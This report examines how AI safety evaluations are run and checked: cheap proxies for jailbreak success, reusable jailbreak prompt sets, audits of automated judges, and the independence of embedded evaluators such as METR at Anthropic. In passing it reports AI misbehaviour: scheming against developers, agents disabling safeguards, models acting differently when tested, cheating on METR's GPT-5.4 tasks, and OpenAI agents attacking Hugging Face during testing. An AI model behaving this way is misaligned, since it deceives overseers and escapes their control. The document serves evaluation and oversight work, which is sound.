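The six attacks together took 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end graphics processor. Direct prompting and prefilling took about one second, and the embedding-space attack about five. At these rates, 300 requests would take about six days with all six attacks, but about five minutes with direct prompting and prefilling.

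Direct prompting ranked models best. Across model families, its rank correlation with the full set of attacks was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests, and it put about 92% of pairs of models in the right order. It also ranked versions of one model well as a defence was trained into it, so a developer could use direct prompting to choose which versions to test with the full attacks.

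But direct prompting doesn't predict the success rate of the full attacks. It generally succeeded on fewer than 5% of requests, except with models that the full attacks broke almost every time. A developer who learns that a model complies with 2% of plain requests knows roughly where it ranks, but not whether a determined attacker would succeed on 20% of requests or 80%. The other two tests had a more linear relationship with the attack success rate, so they are more useful for estimating it. All these proxies are far faster and cheaper than the full attacks, but less accurate about the level of risk.

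Direct prompting also needs enough requests to find some failures. Beyer and colleagues found that it ranked models best with 50 or more requests, and they expect that number to grow as models become safer. Suppose one model complies with 0.5% of plain requests and another with 0.1%. In a test of 300 requests, the first has a 22% chance of showing no failures and the second a 74% chance, so the test will often fail to separate them.

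The method assumes that results on plain requests relate to results on attacks in the same way for new models. The 33 models were mostly below 10 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. A developer could also break the relation by training a model to refuse plain harmful requests without making it harder to attack. None of the six attacks builds up to its request over several turns, so the method may not predict resistance to attacks that do. On HAJailBench, one attack of that kind succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 5% for plain requests and 7% for GCG, one of the six.

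Some of the correlation may come from shared judging errors. Beyer and colleagues counted a success only when two automated judges both flagged the response, which should reduce false alarms. But they used the same two judges for the cheap tests and the expensive attacks. If a model's style misled both judges, the model would look safer or more dangerous than it is on both measures.

### A reusable set of attacks

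Evaluators can also avoid repeating an expensive attack by saving the prompts it produces. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes how to turn attacks into a fixed test set. The evaluator starts with a list of harmful goals and a small group of "development" models. Attack methods turn each goal into many candidate prompts, often using the development models to find wording that works. The evaluator then keeps the most promising candidates and sends the same prompts to every new model. Prompts chosen using several development models should work more widely than prompts tuned to one.

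The saving depends on how many models the evaluator will test. Suppose building the set takes as much computing as full attacks on four models, or 24 days on one processor at the speeds Beyer and colleagues measured. Testing a new model with 300 saved prompts then takes about five minutes. The set starts to save computing with the fifth model, and by the fortieth it has cut the total by about 90%. Every model also gets the same prompts, which removes one of the mismatches that make attack success rates hard to compare.

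A fixed set of prompts isn't tailored to the model being tested, so it gives only a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve. The bound is likely to be loosest for models that differ most from the development models, and those are often the new models that evaluators most want to test. The development models will look too vulnerable because the evaluator chose prompts that work on them, so ranking them against other models on the same set would be unfair.

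A prompt set also loses value once developers can train on it, since a model may learn to refuse those prompts but still answer similar ones. *Jailbreak Distillation* presents its benchmarks as renewable, meaning that an evaluator can generate a new set from new goals or newer development models. Each new set incurs part of the original cost again, and its results can't be compared with older ones unless the evaluator also runs some of the earlier models on it.

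## How can an evaluation method itself be tested?

Cheap judges, short tests and saved prompts are useful only if evaluators know how far off the resulting figures may be. To find out, someone has to test the method, much as a laboratory checks its scales with known weights. Anyone with the outputs and the scoring software, including the evaluators who published the figures, can do most of this testing.

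### An audit in five steps

Suppose an evaluator has collected 10,000 outputs from a model and an automated judge flagged 1,200 of them as harmful, giving a failure rate of 12%. An auditor could check this figure as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs, including ones that the judge passed, and have people label them without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. Run a second judge, from another company, on all the outputs.
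3. Repeat the test with new random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices).
4. Give the judge some outputs whose correct verdicts are already known.
5. Publish the resulting error range.

Suppose people label 500 outputs in the first step, 60 of which the judge had flagged. They find that 45 of the 60 are harmful, as are 5 of the 440 that the judge passed. The failure rate in the sample is 10% (50 of 500), the judge's recall is 90% (45 of 50) and its false positive rate is 3.3% (15 of 450). An auditor who checked only the flagged outputs would have missed the five and put the failure rate at 9%. The labellers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts because they might defer to them. Ideally, two people label each output separately, since their disagreements show how many of the judge's apparent errors are matters of opinion.

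A second automated judge costs little to run, so it can score every output. Two judges can produce similar totals but disagree on many outputs, so the auditor should compare their verdicts one by one and have people read a sample of the disputed outputs. Comparing verdicts can't reveal mistakes that both judges make, so the human sample also has to include outputs that neither judge flagged.

Repeating the test involves two checks. Running the judge again on the same outputs shows how often its verdicts change. Running the model again produces new outputs, and with 10,000 of them, chance should rarely move the failure rate by more than about one percentage point. If the second run gives 15%, something else has probably changed, such as the model version the developer provides. Rerunning the model is the most expensive step for agents, so an auditor might repeat only a random selection of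 tasks. Steady results don't prove that a judge is right, since the judge in Im's study was consistent but mistaken.

An auditor can measure a judge's recall, the share of harmful outputs it catches, even when the model being evaluated almost never produces any. To do this, the auditor mixes outputs that experts have already labelled into the ordinary ones. If 59 of them are confirmed as harmful and the judge catches all 59, it probably misses fewer than 5% of such outputs. The labelled outputs should also include refusals, nonsense and harmless answers on alarming topics. Collections such as JudgeStressTest supply difficult cases ready-made. But labelled cases may be easier to judge than a new model's outputs, so a judge that does well on them may make more mistakes on the new outputs.

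In this example, correcting the 12% with the 500 labels gives a failure rate of 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.1% to 11.9%. The auditor should publish that range alongside the original figure and the results from the second judge and the repeated runs. If one labeller's verdicts alone would give 8% and the other's 13%, the auditor should publish those figures too, because more labels won't settle a disagreement about what counts as harm.

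### What 456 labels buy

An audit needs its own budget, and human labels usually take up much of it. Suppose an auditor expects a judge's false positive rate $F$ to be about 5% and wants to know it to within $d$ = 2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The number of harmless outputs that people have to label is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,F(1-F)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 456.$$

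An expert who spends five minutes on each output needs 38 hours to label 456 outputs. If three experts label every output, the total is 114 hours. RAND found that a human label cost roughly a thousand times as much as an automated verdict. At that ratio, 456 labels cost as much as 456,000 verdicts, so the audit can easily cost more than all the judging it checks.

Recall is harder to measure because it depends only on harmful outputs, and a random sample from a safe model contains very few. The last two columns show how many random outputs people would have to label.

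| What the auditor wants to know | Outputs of the right kind | If the model fails 10% of the time | If it fails 1% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False positive rate of about 5%, within 2 points | 456 harmless | 507 | 461 |
| The same, within 1 point | 1,825 harmless | 2,030 | 1,840 |
| Recall of about 80%, within 5 points | 246 harmful | 2,460 | 24,600 |
| The same, within 2 points | 1,537 harmful | 15,400 | 154,000 |

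Few evaluators can pay for 24,600 labels, so for a safe model they will have to estimate recall mostly from known cases.

Whether 456 labels are enough depends on the model. Suppose a judge with a recall of 95% reports a failure rate of 5.9%, and the audit puts the judge's false positive rate between 3% and 7%. If the false positive rate is 3%, the model's true failure rate is 3.2%. If the false positive rate is 5.9%, the true failure rate could be zero, with every flag a false alarm. The audit has shown that the published figure is too high, but not whether the model is safe enough to release. Narrowing the false positive rate to within 0.2 points would take about 45,600 labels, or about 4,800 with a better judge that wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless outputs.

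The audit and the main test are also paid for from the same budget. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the confidence interval extends about 1.9 points either side of 10%. Doubling the number of outputs the judge rules on would reduce this only to 1.8 points, while doubling the human labels from 500 to 1,000 would reduce it to 1.4. An evaluator who already has thousands of automated verdicts should usually spend any extra money on human labels to check them.

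### Version cards, logs and a robot that does nothing

Some checks need no human labels. Faulty software on the VLA-Arena robot leaderboard penalized robots for falls that never happened. Jiang's audit of the leaderboard led to four recommendations, each of which would have made the fault easier to find.

A version card for each evaluator records the exact version of the scoring software and the simulator, the starting positions and the random seeds. Jiang also plans to release a fuller card for the audit, listing known defects and the groups of tasks they affect. The fuller card includes hardware because the measured cost of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, depended on the graphics processor that ran it. Its cost was 6.1 units lower than SmolVLA's in one set of runs and 9.3 units lower in earlier runs on a different processor.

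The next recommendation is to log every attempt and every rule that added to its cost score. When the scoring software changes, anyone can then rescore the old attempts without rerunning the robot. Saving the random seeds isn't enough. When Jiang ran SmolVLA with the same seeds under both versions of the software, its actions matched in only 121 of 600 attempts on one group of tasks. Detailed logs also let other people redo the arithmetic. An auditor who hadn't seen Jiang's analysis code used separate scripts to recalculate every reported statistic from the raw outputs.

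Jiang also recommends automatically testing the software with a robot that never moves every time someone changes the code. This needs only an ordinary processor, whereas the whole study, including the new robot runs, took 63 hours on graphics processors. The test can reveal only false alarms, so software that never recorded a fall would pass. The current version of VLA-Arena still has the wrong reference positions in its code, but it passes because it now checks only whether an object has tilted. Evaluators therefore also need the opposite test, such as a robot that knocks over every object on purpose.

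The last recommendation is to report costs separately for successful and failed attempts. Jiang's figures for the identical recordings of two models show why:

| Software version and model | Average cost when it succeeded | Average cost when it failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Released, π0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Released, SmolVLA | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| Current, π0 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Current, SmolVLA | 0.4 | 23.7 |

Nearly all the cost came from successes under the released version and from failures under the current one. Under the released version, SmolVLA had a higher cost per success than π0 but a lower overall cost, because it succeeded in only 36% of attempts, compared with 89% for π0. A reader couldn't have known from the overall costs alone that they depended so heavily on success.

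All four practices would also work for language models. A version card for an automated judge would give the model version, the grading instructions, the settings and the threshold for "harmful". The equivalent of the motionless robot is a chatbot that refuses everything, which should get a harm rate of zero. A judge that flags refusals, as OpenAI's moderation tool did, would fail that test. The same chatbot can be used to test a benchmark, which is badly designed if it gives the chatbot a perfect overall score. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to count unnecessary refusals as failures alongside harmful answers.

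### The judge's share of the variance

A motionless robot works as a test because everyone knows the right answer. Many evaluations have no known right answer, and neither do wargames, in which an umpire decides whether each move succeeds. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) proposes borrowing eleven wargaming practices for AI evaluation. One is to report what share of the variance in scores comes from the judge rather than from the work being judged.

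Epstein tested some of these ideas on 378 scripted moves from nine games about the aftermath of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In each move, a player states the odds of success, the umpire turns them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decides the outcome. Epstein replayed the moves with the same die rolls but different umpires, so any change in an outcome came from the umpire. The umpire was a fixed rulebook, a language-model judge that could adjust the rulebook's number, a judge that set the number alone, or a panel of four judges.

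The choice of judge accounted for only 1.0% of the variance in the odds the umpires gave. The choice between adjusting the rulebook and judging freely accounted for 0.2%, the combination of judge and method for 5.6%, and the moves for 34.0%. The other 59.2% was unexplained.

The choice of judge mattered more than its share of the variance suggests. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7.7% of outcomes when the judge could only adjust the rulebook's number, and 17.5% when it judged freely. The share of variance doesn't reflect all these changes because it measures whether one judge is more generous than another on average. If one judge passes only the first five of ten answers and another passes only the last five, they disagree on every answer, but the judge's share of the variance is zero because both pass half. Similarly, Epstein's panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes,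 but the number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279.

Running the same judge twice was more informative. A second run changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the judge adjusted the rulebook's number, but 14% to 16% when it judged freely. Most of the difference between Opus and Gemini therefore also appeared between two runs of one judge. Changing the judge added about 3 points, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that. An evaluator who compares two judges without rerunning either could easily mistake random variation for a difference between them.

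Two of the other ideas failed. Epstein expected the panel's members to disagree most about the moves whose outcomes were easiest to change, which would have made their disagreement a useful warning, but the correlation was only 0.02. The panel's members could also answer "not sure", as people can in some wargames, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Their lowest stated confidence was 0.56, above the threshold of 0.4 for abstaining.

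Counting how many rulings each conclusion rests on was a better guide to its stability. The exercise's published finding that a new generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work rested on 15 rulings, and its frequency changed under four of the six AI umpires and in every rerun. The finding that a condition on releasing future agents would be adopted rested on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games on every umpire's first run and dropped to eight games in one rerun. Epstein offers this as a hypothesis because there were only four findings to compare.

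Epstein only partly tested the use of panels and the effect of the software that runs the judge. Five of the eleven practices remain untested, including logging a reason for each verdict and having an outside person audit the log. Nobody has yet checked whether the results carry over from games to ordinary AI grading. No people ruled on the 378 moves either, so the experiment shows which method is steadier but not which is more accurate. (Epstein founded a consultancy that runs wargames and could profit if evaluators adopted these practices.)

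Epstein proposes that evaluators publish a short statement about how they graded. It would give the judging method, the judge's full settings, the grading instructions, agreement between judges, the judge's share, the results of a human audit, the number of rulings behind each conclusion, and the share of verdicts that change in a rerun. The judge's share can also mean its share of the final score, which is easier to interpret. If a program awards 85 of 100 points and a judge awards the other 15, changing the judge can move the score by at most 15 points, which could still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

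### Three sets of recommendations

Developers and governments have also published advice on how to design and report evaluations. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, for example, defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. This covers both harmful requests and innocent questions where a wrong answer would be dangerous, such as a question about the dose of a drug. A judge that only checks whether the model complied with a harmful request would miss the second kind.

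*Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic's advice for developers who test their own products, recommends using a judge other than the tested model and giving it a list of checkable claims instead of a scale from 1 to 5. Martin's software has Claude grade a handful of cases and then prompts the developer for feedback on them. This can expose bad instructions, but a handful of cases is too few to establish the judge's error rate. If a person checks five verdicts and finds no mistakes, the judge could still be wrong up to 45% of the time, at 95% confidence.

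Martin also suggests two quick checks. A task that a model fails in every run may be impossible or ambiguous, and if stronger models don't score higher, the grader may be faulty. The second check suits tests of ability better than tests of safety, because a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) focuses on whether a test measured what it was meant to measure. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating what a model can do, testing a safeguard or comparing models, because each purpose needs a different set-up. It also asks them to review samples in every assessment for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. In METR's test of GPT-5.4, the estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that some successes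 came from cheating. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment and other propensities, which Anthropic's guide covers.

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is a post by Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, in a series by members of the international government network on AI measurement. ISED wants evaluators to publish the AI judge's instructions and version, and to say how much people checked its verdicts. It also wants almost all reports to include confidence intervals. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has an interval from 74% to 89%. ISED treats the judge's mistakes separately, as errors that human spot-checks can catch.

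| Guidance | Checking the judge | Sample size | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin, for product tests | use a different model as judge, consult a person on a handful of verdicts | real transcripts and bug reports, plus 5 to 10 handwritten cases | keep variation between runs low |
| OpenAI, for outside evaluators | review samples every time | no minimum, but report attempts and token budget | no request for confidence intervals; call a score a lower bound if a larger budget would still raise it |
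| ISED, for all evaluators | disclose the judge's instructions, its version and the extent of human checking | no minimum | confidence intervals almost always |

Neither OpenAI nor ISED asks for the judge's recall and false positive rate, or specifies how many outputs people should label. An evaluator could follow both sets of advice, report that people spot-checked 20 verdicts and found no mistakes, and still be using a judge that is wrong 14% of the time. A fixed minimum would be hard to justify, since the right number depends on the failure rate and on the decision at stake. But evaluators could still report the number of labels and the resulting error range.

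ISED and OpenAI differ on what else evaluators should disclose. ISED asks them to declare conflicts of interest, which OpenAI's playbook doesn't mention. OpenAI asks for the expected cost of each success, since an attack that rarely works may still be worthwhile if attempts are cheap. ISED also advises evaluators to withhold much of their test data, so that developers can't train on it, and to keep attack methods secret. This makes it hard for the public to audit an evaluation, but ISED suggests giving sensitive details to trusted bodies, which could relabel the outputs.

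### Judges that check judges

Because human labels are expensive, evaluators may test a cheaper automated judge against a stronger one instead. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

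The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier, so it equals recall only if that classifier is always right. Suppose the classifier catches 80% of harmful conversations and raises no false alarms. Self-assessment then catches 78% of that 80%, or 62% of all harmful conversations. It may also catch any share of the 20% that the classifier missed, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Using another automated method as the standard could also mislabel real misuse as false positives, since Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

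If another judge is added to check the stronger classifier, that judge needs checking too. Jiang faced this problem in a side study of whether VLA-Arena's cost rules match what an observer would call unsafe. People were originally going to judge 280 recorded segments, but two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 replaced them. The copies agreed well, scoring 0.77 for agreement. But when the first copy was wrong, the second was also wrong 75% of the time, compared with 3% when the first was right. Jiang therefore treats their agreement as evidence that one judge is consistent, not that two observers agree. The side study's main test was inconclusive, and the audit's conclusions don't depend on it.

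Epstein reports that, in a separate benchmark on Australian clinical policy, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to one question. An AI auditor checking the answer key accepted their answer over the official source's, which was correct.

The chain of judges has to end in a check against known facts or human labels. The facts can be ones that someone has arranged or can look up, such as a robot that never moved, a false claim planted on a website or the text of a policy. Most questions about harm require human labels, from experts if the subject is technical. People don't have to check every judge directly. They could label 456 harmless outputs to check a strong judge, which could then check cheaper judges on 100,000 outputs. However, if those labels only narrow the strong judge's false positive rate to between 3% and 7%, the rate for a cheap judge that matched it on all 100,000 would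 be just as uncertain.

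## Who should audit the organisations that evaluate AI?

Checks on judges and scoring software are useful only if someone runs them properly and reports the results honestly. Usually the evaluator that produced the figure does both, and outside evaluators depend on the developers they check. They need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, computing credits to test it at scale, and often permission to publish. METR's investigation at OpenAI, for example, depended on free use of the company's models. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators may have a conflict of interest when developers pay them or buy other services from them.

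There is also no agreed standard for judging an evaluator's work. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards exist yet for what information evaluators inside a company should see, or for how they should report what they find. An accountant who skips a required check has broken a published rule, but an AI evaluator who reads 20 transcripts when 200 were needed may not have broken any.

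### A veto that Anthropic didn't use, and redactions that it made

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues that its models pose a certain level of catastrophic risk. METR has reviewed several of these reports on different terms, which gives some evidence of how much the terms matter.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the claim that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate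 for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic used neither right, so a critical review came out even though the developer could have stopped it. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but didn't change its conclusions.

The veto is still a problem for readers, who see only the reviews that developers allow. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 40 of them critical, and developers block half of the critical ones. Readers then see 80 reviews, of which 25% are critical instead of 40%. Even an unused veto can change a review, if the reviewers soften their text so that developers won't block it.

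METR worked under different terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks on site. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

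METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers can check little of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

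| | October 2026 review | November 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | risk from misaligned models | effect of AI on the speed of research |
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal report | internal report, company data, about fifteen interviews |
| Anthropic's power over the text | veto it or redact any part | redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | nothing | most of the evidence METR found most informative |

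METR learned more in November but could disclose less of it. Two cases don't establish a rule, and the speed of research is probably a more commercially sensitive subject than misalignment. But some conflict between access and disclosure is hard to avoid, because evaluators with deep access see more secrets.

The redactions matter more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. A reader loses little by trusting whoever saw the evidence when it is clear, but another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from ambiguous evidence. The published part of the analysis shows how large such differences can be. Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores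 gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval.

Deep access did reveal a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements that outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was more reassuring than the private version, though it wasn't false.

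METR also published a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Evaluators inside the company

The November assessment resembles embedded evaluation, in which an outside organisation's staff work inside a developer with access similar to that of its employees. These evaluators don't have to wait until the model is finished, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research considers that too late to start testing. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports his view. OpenAI's agents carried it out during internal testing, so even a perfect test of the finished model could not have prevented it.

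Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Under Apollo's design, the developer makes specific safety claims, and the evaluators test them and publish the results. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

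Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring catches at least 99% of its agents' attempts to disable safeguards. An embedded evaluator could find out which agents the monitoring covers, then stage some attempts and count how many it misses. By the rule of three, supporting the claim takes about 300 attempts without a miss. Casting doubt on it can take far fewer, because if the claim were true, three or more misses in 50 attempts would happen only about 1.4% of the time. An evaluator outside the company could do none of this, because the monitoring runs on internal systems.

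Specific claims also give anyone who later audits the evaluator something definite to check. However, a developer may leave an important risk out of its claims. METR's earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report illustrates both points. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and that the survey provided little evidence anyway because of its size, framing and coarse questions. A claim-based evaluation should catch these faults, because they are in the stated argument. But METR also objected that the argument ignored how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely. An evaluator who tested only the stated claims might not have raised that objection.

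By mid-October 2026, Anthropic had given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators that include expertise in testing frontier models, including how such tests go wrong, and independence, which means not owning equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

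Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under these terms, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. The same article cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, who thinks that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help most with redaction, since a second evaluator could run them again without having to trust the first. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.)

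### Social ties, free tokens and revocable access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, has no legal authority over the company it evaluates and stays only as long as that company lets it.

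Gyges also argues that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens, which the developers sell. Some of its funding comes indirectly from a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

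The last objection is that METR is too small to audit Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges' account, and Anthropic has thousands. The six people now inside Anthropic are already about a sixth of METR's staff. Six seems very few if, as Maurice Chiodo believes, an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team.

The ties are real, but METR disclosed them itself, and free tokens are hard to avoid when a test needs millions of dollars' worth of computing. Anthropic's new terms remove the veto but still let it end the arrangement. METR claims less for its work than Amodei does. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the industry-level text, which METR calls a meaningful improvement, but METR also says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

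METR's record is ambiguous evidence about capture, the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the organisation it oversees. METR criticised Anthropic's arguments or reporting in its May, October and November reviews of the Risk Reports, which suggests that it doesn't just approve whatever it sees. But each time, it also agreed that the risk was low or very low. An independent evaluator would do this if the models weren't dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. An evaluator anxious to keep its access might also criticise the argument while accepting the conclusion that matters most to the company. We could tell these explanations apart only if the risk were high, or if an evaluator without ties to Anthropic reviewed the same evidence.

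Paying a larger firm creates a different kind of dependence. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture, and that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic's fees. But it also earns money helping businesses deploy AI, which could make it reluctant to upset a major supplier.

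### Terms for evaluators

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. They ask AI companies not to own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. They also want each company to have several evaluators, who would be protected against retaliation, have the same access as highly privileged employees, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.

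These conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, provided the money doesn't depend on the results. But an evaluator whose contract comes up for renewal every year knows it could lose the next one by writing a harsh report, even if no clause mentions the findings. The signatories partly address this by asking for funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. Pooled funding would be more secure, because no single developer could withdraw it.

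The signatories would also limit redactions to a set period and to critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. The November redactions might have met the second condition, since facts that help a competitor can be intellectual property. The time limit would have made more difference, because details of how fast a company's research moved in 2026 will probably be much less useful to its rivals in 2028, when independent researchers could still use them to check METR's reasoning.

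Someone also needs to decide whether each redaction is justified. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. A second evaluator or a government institute could compare the full text with the published version and report whether the redactions changed readers' impressions, without publishing the redacted material.

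The Forum also has a standard called AEF-1, and according to the letter, Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. Dave and colleagues write that the minimum conditions the Forum proposed in 2025 cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and recusal (withdrawing from a case because of a conflict of interest). Rules like these can make an evaluator more independent, but they don't show that it is good at finding problems.

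### Inspecting the inspectors

The question of who audits the auditors has already come up in accountancy, which Gyges uses as the standard for independence. Before 2002, American accountancy firms largely reviewed one another's work. Then the energy company Enron collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to register the firms that audit listed companies, inspect samples of their audits and punish bad work. The Act also restricted the consulting that a firm could sell to companies it audited, and required the partner in charge of a company's audit to step down after five years.

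Companies still choose and pay their own auditors under this system. The inspectors are funded by mandatory fees on listed companies and brokers, so no company can cut off their funding after a bad report. AI evaluation could copy this arrangement even if developers keep paying for their own evaluations. A small independent body that inspected a sample of those evaluations would cost far less than one that repeated them all.

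Accounting inspectors can check an audit against detailed, settled rules, but an inspector of AI evaluators would have few rules to apply. A bad set of rules could make every evaluator use the same faulty method.

Accreditation, in which an official body certifies that an evaluator is competent, needs more than a review of paperwork. An accreditor could give evaluators some models with planted flaws, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage code, and some without, then count how many flaws each evaluator finds and how many it wrongly reports. Evaluators already test automated judges this way, using cases with known answers. A small test would be imprecise, however. If an evaluator found eight of ten flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 44% to 97%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training.

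Rotation addresses a different problem. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see things as the staff do. But new evaluators have to learn the systems again. The investigators at OpenAI corrected a basic misunderstanding about the agents' messages only after further visits. If a new team needs three months to learn how a company works, a team replaced every year would use a quarter of its time learning, compared with 5% for a team replaced every five years. Changing a few people at a time, as accountancy firms do with the partner in charge, keeps more of the knowledge but does not reduce an organisation's own dependence on the developer.

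The most direct check on an evaluator is to have a second one measure the same thing. Suppose each runs 1,000 trials, and one reports that a model fails 6% of the time and the other 10%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one comparison in 1,000, so the two have probably used different prompts, settings or judges. An auditor can then look for the difference. The evaluators could save money by judging the same set of outputs, which would also remove chance differences between the outputs, but this would test only their judging, not their choice of prompts.

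A company can have several evaluators and still lack this check. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, but if one tests for biological risks and another for misalignment, neither's results can be used to check the other's. For an assessment like METR's in November, a second team would have to see the same confidential evidence and write down its own estimate before reading METR's. Brinsa attributes the judgement that progress had about doubled to most of the METR staff on the assessment, not to all of them. Two teams may also agree because they have made the same mistake, which is likely if a developer gives both of them the same incomplete data.

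Common procedures would make comparisons easier. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that developers hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which would keep the questions private but publish the results. Until such organisations exist, developers could agree on shared methods for running public benchmarks and sign a joint report. The precedent is Euro NCAP, which has published standardised crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because they want strong safety ratings. Crash tests have a great advantage over AI evaluations, however, because an AI model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

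Publishing more evidence would reduce the need to trust any evaluator's judgement. An outsider who has the outputs, the judge's instructions and the labels can repeat much of the analysis, as Jiang did with the robot leaderboard. But evaluators can't always publish their test questions, because developers could train on them.

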